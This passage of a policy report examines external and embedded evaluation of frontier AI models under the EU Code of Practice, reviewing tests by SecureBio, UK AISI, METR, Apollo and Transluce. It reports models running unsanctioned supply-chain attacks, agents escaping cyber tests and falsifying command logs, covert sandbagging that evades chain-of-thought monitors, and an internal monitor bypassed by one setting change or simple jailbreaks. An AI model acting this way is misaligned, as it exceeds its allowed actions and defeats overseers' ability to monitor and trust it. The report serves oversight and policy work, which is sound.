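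Google and xAI reported longer tests but did not name the testers, so outsiders could not check their expertise or independence. The figures for xAI come only from the company's own survey answers. Both models are more than a year old and a poor guide to how the companies test Gemini 4 or the current Grok. The comparison did not cover Mistral AI, the best-known European signatory.

xAI reported that it completed all external safety tests before using Grok 4 widely inside the company, while OpenAI completed its external tests after it had started using its own model widely. The Code allows either order, but finishing the tests first protects better against a model that causes harm inside the company.

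Anthropic, Google and xAI reported that they did not retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offered to do the same on request, if technically feasible. OpenAI's approach reverses the Code's default, under which evaluators do not have to ask for privacy.

Among the non-signatories, the comparison found no mention of external testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported giving evaluators a helpful-only version of its model, unlimited queries, and freedom to publish after release without its approval. The one evaluator it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is subordinate to a Chinese ministry and tested for "general safety issues". A provider can therefore offer good access without signing the Code, but good access does not guarantee that the tests cover the Code's four risks.

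### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the clearest public case of an outside finding that apparently changed a model before release. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the model with different safeguards. One version lacked biological classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, but still had the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model. Another version, which OpenAI has not released, had neither safeguard.

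In one test, SecureBio measured whether the model would help someone evade the screening that suppliers of made-to-order DNA use to catch dangerous sequences. Earlier OpenAI models, tested before release with their classifiers off, had refused every request, but the new model refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio warns that such help could still be useful for dangerous sequences.

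SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. Without classifiers, the updated model refused every request in the test. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

The practical effect was probably modest, because every version with the full safeguards had refused these requests from the start. The trained refusals matter when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, or when OpenAI switches the classifiers off for a trusted customer. OpenAI also knew which behaviour SecureBio had reported, so a perfect score on the same benchmark is weaker evidence of a general fix than a good score on a new benchmark would be.

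The case also bears on the Code's exemption for similar models. SecureBio found no large increase in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%, but it did slightly worse than its predecessor on other tests. The important change was in the safeguards, and an outside evaluator found it within five business days. A provider that looked only at these test scores might be tempted to skip external evaluation for biological risk.

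### UK AISI and OpenAI's models

UK AISI had less opportunity to check a repair when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its external red-teaming had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. However, UK AISI could not properly verify this itself. Other outsiders had apparently tested the final configuration, but the public learned of their results only through OpenAI. Transformer's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release is therefore slightly too harsh.

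In several incidents earlier in 2026, AI agents attacked real systems outside the cybersecurity test they were supposed to complete. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute looked for this behaviour before the model's release. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so no attack could reach a real system, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

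*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of the simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software the target relies on. The model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. UK AISI found more unsanctioned attack activity with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The 29.2% figure is for the model without its classifiers, so the rate in public use should be lower.

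It is unclear whether this finding affected the release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and UK AISI published its results on 28 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new system that monitors the released model for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools. That is a sensible response to unsanctioned attacks, but OpenAI says its own internal use of the model shaped these safeguards.

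UK AISI has since tested both models on a harder task, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers followed a security review and planted no weaknesses (UK AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). With its safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The result agrees with OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber capability. UK AISI published the result on 1 December, two weeks after the model's release, so customers choosing the model on its first day could not use the result.

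### METR and Anthropic's models

METR has assessed whether Anthropic's recent models could automate AI research. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, was closer to a review of the company's evidence than to a full set of independent tests. METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of API access.

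Mythos 5.1 did much better than earlier Claude models at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on two tasks that require more judgement, open-ended research and assessing conceptual arguments. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This agreed with Anthropic's assessment, so it gave no reason to change the release. METR said it was not verifying whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

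This kind of review is useful because METR could hardly have run 212 benchmarks in ten days, and an interview can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in scores. But if Anthropic's benchmarks had a common flaw, it would probably have affected METR's conclusions too.

The next release, Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, led to an open dispute. In September, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research as one reason Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold. Shortly before the November release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just under a doubling, and possibly as much as 3.

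Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to this decision and also complains that Anthropic has not made clear what biological test results would have triggered its next threshold. The second complaint is more useful for external evaluation. Reasonable people can disagree about METR's estimate because it is uncertain, but an outside result can constrain a company much more if the company has said beforehand what result would change its decision.

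METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, examined the AI agents that four companies, including the non-signatory Meta, used internally. It did not assess whether a particular model was ready for release, so it could not replace external evaluation under Appendix 3.5, but it covered the period of internal use that the appendix largely leaves out. METR later used the report as background for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, so a broad study of this kind can make a short test more informative.

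### How practice compares with the Code

Of the six models with testing times in the table, four were tested for less than the Code's example of 20 business days. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been tested for more or less than that, and only Grok 4 was clearly tested for longer. A shorter test does not in itself breach the Code. SecureBio and METR could reuse methods and knowledge from earlier models, which helps to justify their 15 and 10 days. Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week is much harder to justify.

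Total access time can also be misleading. SecureBio had access to some version of GPT-6.2 Astra for 15 business days, but to the updated versions for only six, counting the day it received them. Release schedules make longer tests difficult. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart, so a test of 20 business days would have taken up four of those weeks.

OpenAI and xAI gave evaluators helpful-only versions of their models, which was a clear strength, and Anthropic also lets outsiders test versions without harmlessness training. But nothing in the accounts behind the table indicates that evaluators could examine activations or gradients, or fine-tune the models. Charnock and colleagues would class all of this access as black-box, even where evaluators could read the model's chain of thought.

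Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less informative. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. UK AISI found that, without writing down any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for the hardest problems it can solve, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

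The model was instructed to behave this way, so these results are not evidence that it hides its abilities without being told to. Still, they make access to activations and fine-tuning more valuable, because an evaluator who can only read the model's output may now miss much more than in 2025.

**Risks.** Publicly documented external evaluations repeatedly cover loss of control and cyber offence. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for alignment in addition to its cyber tests, and Apollo Research also tested the model for alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also discusses misaligned behaviour that UK AISI found in GPT-6.2 Astra. Biological risk is fairly well covered, chemical risk less so. None of the evaluators that OpenAI named for GPT-5 had a stated task in radiological or nuclear risk, although Google's unnamed testers covered both, along with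 biological and chemical risk.

The largest gap in external testing appears to be harmful manipulation. Anthropic itself tested whether Mythos 5.1 could conduct an influence campaign, and the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with the company's second risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. An outside study with human participants would have been especially useful. The system card has separate sections on external testing of AI research ability, cyber safeguards and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), but none on external testing for manipulation.

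### Why public documents cannot settle compliance

Anthropic may have complied with the Code despite the gap on manipulation. It may have searched for an evaluator and found none, or concluded that Mythos 5.1 was similarly safe to an older model. Either reason would belong in the Model Report, which is not public, and the Code does not require a system card to repeat it.

According to its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as an earlier model. This judgment resembles the comparison needed for the Code's exemption, but a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic claimed the exemption or had outsiders test for this risk anyway.

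It is equally hard to tell which tests a company counts towards its duty. UK AISI tests many models under voluntary arrangements, and a provider may or may not name it as an external evaluator in the Model Report. Anthropic states more directly that it engages external evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it meets the Code, and that their input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. This statement closely matches what the Code calls for, but does not show which findings affected those determinations or decisions.

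Some of the evidence behind public conclusions is secret. METR used one source for Mythos 5.1 that it could not disclose, and the public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted. Many of the redacted passages concern measures of how much AI accelerates the company's research, which an outsider would need to assess Anthropic's dispute with METR's estimate.

The AI Office can fill in most of these gaps by comparing the Model Reports with what evaluators have published. Signatories could also make public scrutiny much easier by adding a short table to each system card, with one row for each systemic risk. Each row would list the evaluator, the dates and depth of its access to each version, and whether it may publish. If no outsider tested for a risk, the row would give the exemption the signatory relied on. Little of this would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

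## Would evaluators placed inside the companies do better?

Evaluators working inside a company can find weaknesses in how it trains, monitors and uses its models. Tests of a finished model mostly miss these weaknesses. Inside evaluators add less when assessing what the finished model can do, such as whether it helps people make a virus. They also depend even more on the company's cooperation than evaluators working outside it. By early December 2026, outsiders had completed two short assessments of this kind, and longer ones were just beginning.

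In its call of 27 November, the European Commission defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified, independent outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation so that they can assess systemic risks over an extended period. A pre-release test usually covers one model that is nearly ready for customers. An embedded team can also study models the company never releases, versions saved during training (checkpoints), and records of what the company's own AI agents did. It can ask the engineers about anything it does not understand.

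### What the first two assessments found

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to GovAI, the system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. The system also missed the work of subagents, to which an agent delegates tasks. Simple jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors had been warned about the attack.

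METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was in the software around the model, so testing the model through an API could not have revealed it. Three weeks is 15 working days, fewer than the 20 in the Code's example, so access rather than extra time made the difference.

The second assessment was an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research carried it out at OpenAI in July and August, staying six days on site instead of the planned two. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that in roughly 7% of them, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own commands. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents,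 which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000.

OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents escaped. An outsider who sees only a high average rate of monitoring therefore cannot tell whether the gaps are where the danger is greatest.

### What a test of the finished model misses

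According to Apollo Research, a test of the final version misses more than harm during internal use. Many risks depend on the company's controls and practices as well as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in normal use.

Training records can also contain evidence that the finished model does not show. GovAI describes how Anthropic mistakenly based rewards partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which is hard to detect by reading the reasoning later. The case shows why Apollo Research wants third parties to review whole training runs, including the rewards, the data and the developer's response to warning signs. It does not prove that outsiders are necessary, because Anthropic disclosed the error itself.

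These advantages mostly apply to evaluating loss of control. To measure how much a model helps an amateur chemist, evaluators need a helpful-only version and expertise in chemistry, and working inside the company adds little. Someone also has to test the safeguards that customers will get, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A company could still offer embedded evaluation in place of such tests. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, and that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. The two decisions may be unrelated, but a regulator should not accept one kind of access as an excuse for withholding the other.

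### From pledges to pilots

That chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his commitment in an essay calling for slower AI development. Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that the access is meant to be permanent. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged employee-level access the same day. GovAI also counts Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as general supporters of the idea.

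OpenAI published the first detailed terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such placement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

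Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six people for four months. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out a tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

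The pilot is meant to examine all four at OpenAI, but a dispute broke out within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

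It is too early to know who is right. OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, according to its description quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This wording gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over what to share, but it does promise access to more than one model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, so the public can at least follow the argument.

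Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance.

### The AI Office's questions and the proposed answers

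The AI Office will hold an online workshop in January 2027 and choose participants from those who submit proposals. It especially wants to hear from people who have done embedded evaluations or published ideas about them. Its questions cover qualifications, access and transparency. For example, it asks whether evaluators should see training data and incident records or get notice of new training methods, and on what grounds a provider may delay a report.

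The two fullest sets of answers are in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September and GovAI's white paper of 21 September. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares these answers with the terms Transluce accepted.

| Question | AI Evaluator Forum | GovAI | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | Several expert organisations without other significant business with AI companies | Teams that together have the expertise, from several organisations where necessary | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves |
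| What access? | That of highly privileged employees, except to customers' data | That of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers; the company must explain refusals | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
| For how long? | No set period | Continuously | Six weeks |
| What can they publish? | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redactions on narrow grounds | Detailed reports at least every quarter, stating whether redactions affect the conclusions | A report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
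| Where do disputes go? | Directly to the board or a similar body | To a senior safety employee, then the board, and later a government body | To OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

The proposals agree on most principles but differ on how much to concede to companies. To ease companies' fears about their reputations, GovAI suggests that exit clauses could let them withdraw before evaluators publish. A company would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were worst. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with GovAI's own call for quarterly reports and with the AI Evaluator Forum's demand that companies allow publication subject only to redactions.

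They also differ on what an evaluator should look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This produces a clear verdict and makes it obvious when access was too narrow to reach one. GovAI wants evaluators to search more widely for problems nobody had thought of, such as the labelling flaw at Anthropic. A sensible contract would reserve some time for each approach.

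Hungary's proposal would put EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena. The other proposals rely mainly on private organisations that the company invites. A public team would have no contract with the company to lose. But if each team had six people, like Apollo's, covering six companies would require all 36 staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit.

### New dangers

Evaluators who spend months beside a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions, so rotation and cooling-off periods matter more than in a short test. However, rotation removes people who have learned how the company's systems work, and that knowledge is much of what makes embedding useful. Rotating one or two evaluators at a time would preserve more of it. The engineers may also change their behaviour, for instance by moving awkward conversations to channels the evaluators cannot see.

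An evaluator with more access sees more confidential material that it cannot publish. Transluce may learn something alarming about an internal-only model and be unable to tell the public. Its complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but keeps the matter within OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

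The effect on security is mixed. On-site evaluators overhear conversations and learn methods that competitors would want. But a company that lets them work on its own machines does not have to expose sensitive systems over the internet, so GovAI regards stronger security as a benefit of embedding. It also suggests logging evaluators' activity, though the Code's ban on storing test runs without permission would still apply on site.

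Embedding also makes the shortage of evaluators worse. Apollo's pilot will take about 104 person-weeks if all six people are there full time. A pre-release test takes 24, on the earlier assumption of four people for six weeks, so the pilot uses about as much labour as four such tests. A permanent team of six at each of eight providers would need 48 people, more than the 39 testers in the middle scenario for all pre-release testing.

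### Does embedded evaluation fit the Code?

An embedded team can satisfy Appendix 3.5 for a particular risk if it meets the Code's criteria and tests the model in time for the full risk assessment. The appendix does not require evaluators to work outside the company's offices. A standing team could make compliance easier, because the company would not have to search for evaluators before each release. The company would also find it hard to claim that no qualified evaluators were available for a risk the team already covers.

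Much of what embedded teams do, though, would not count as the model evaluations that Appendix 3.5 calls for. Attacking a model's monitors arguably qualifies as a test of safeguards, but checking whether staff respond to alerts in time does not. OpenAI's pilots focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they would not replace external tests for biological risk or harmful manipulation.

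Signatories might one day have to accept embedded evaluators because the Code so often requires the state of the art. Part of this argument comes from Apollo Research (2026). The Code demands rigorous tests that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, which is difficult when models can recognise tests. If evaluators can overcome this problem only with access to training checkpoints and internal logs, tests without that access may no longer meet the Code's standard.

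The argument is not yet strong, because two short assessments and a few unfinished pilots hardly establish a standard, and a company's own staff can examine the checkpoints. The Office's request for views on the state of the art in embedded evaluation also does not imply that embedding is the state of the art for assessing risk. The argument would be much stronger if the pilots found serious problems that both the companies' staff and ordinary external evaluators had missed.

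A firm duty would require a change to the Code. The drafters would have to extend external evaluation to cover the company's practices as well as its models, and the months before release. They would also have to write rules on talking to staff, widening the scope and publishing results. They could conveniently make these changes during the review due by the summer of 2027, and could take some of the wording from the January workshop.

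Other steps would probably need a change to the Act. A revised Code would still not bind Meta or the Chinese developers. The Commission can already obtain the same access as employees for a single evaluation under Article 92, but that power does not clearly extend to a permanent team of the kind Hungary proposes. The Act's duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.
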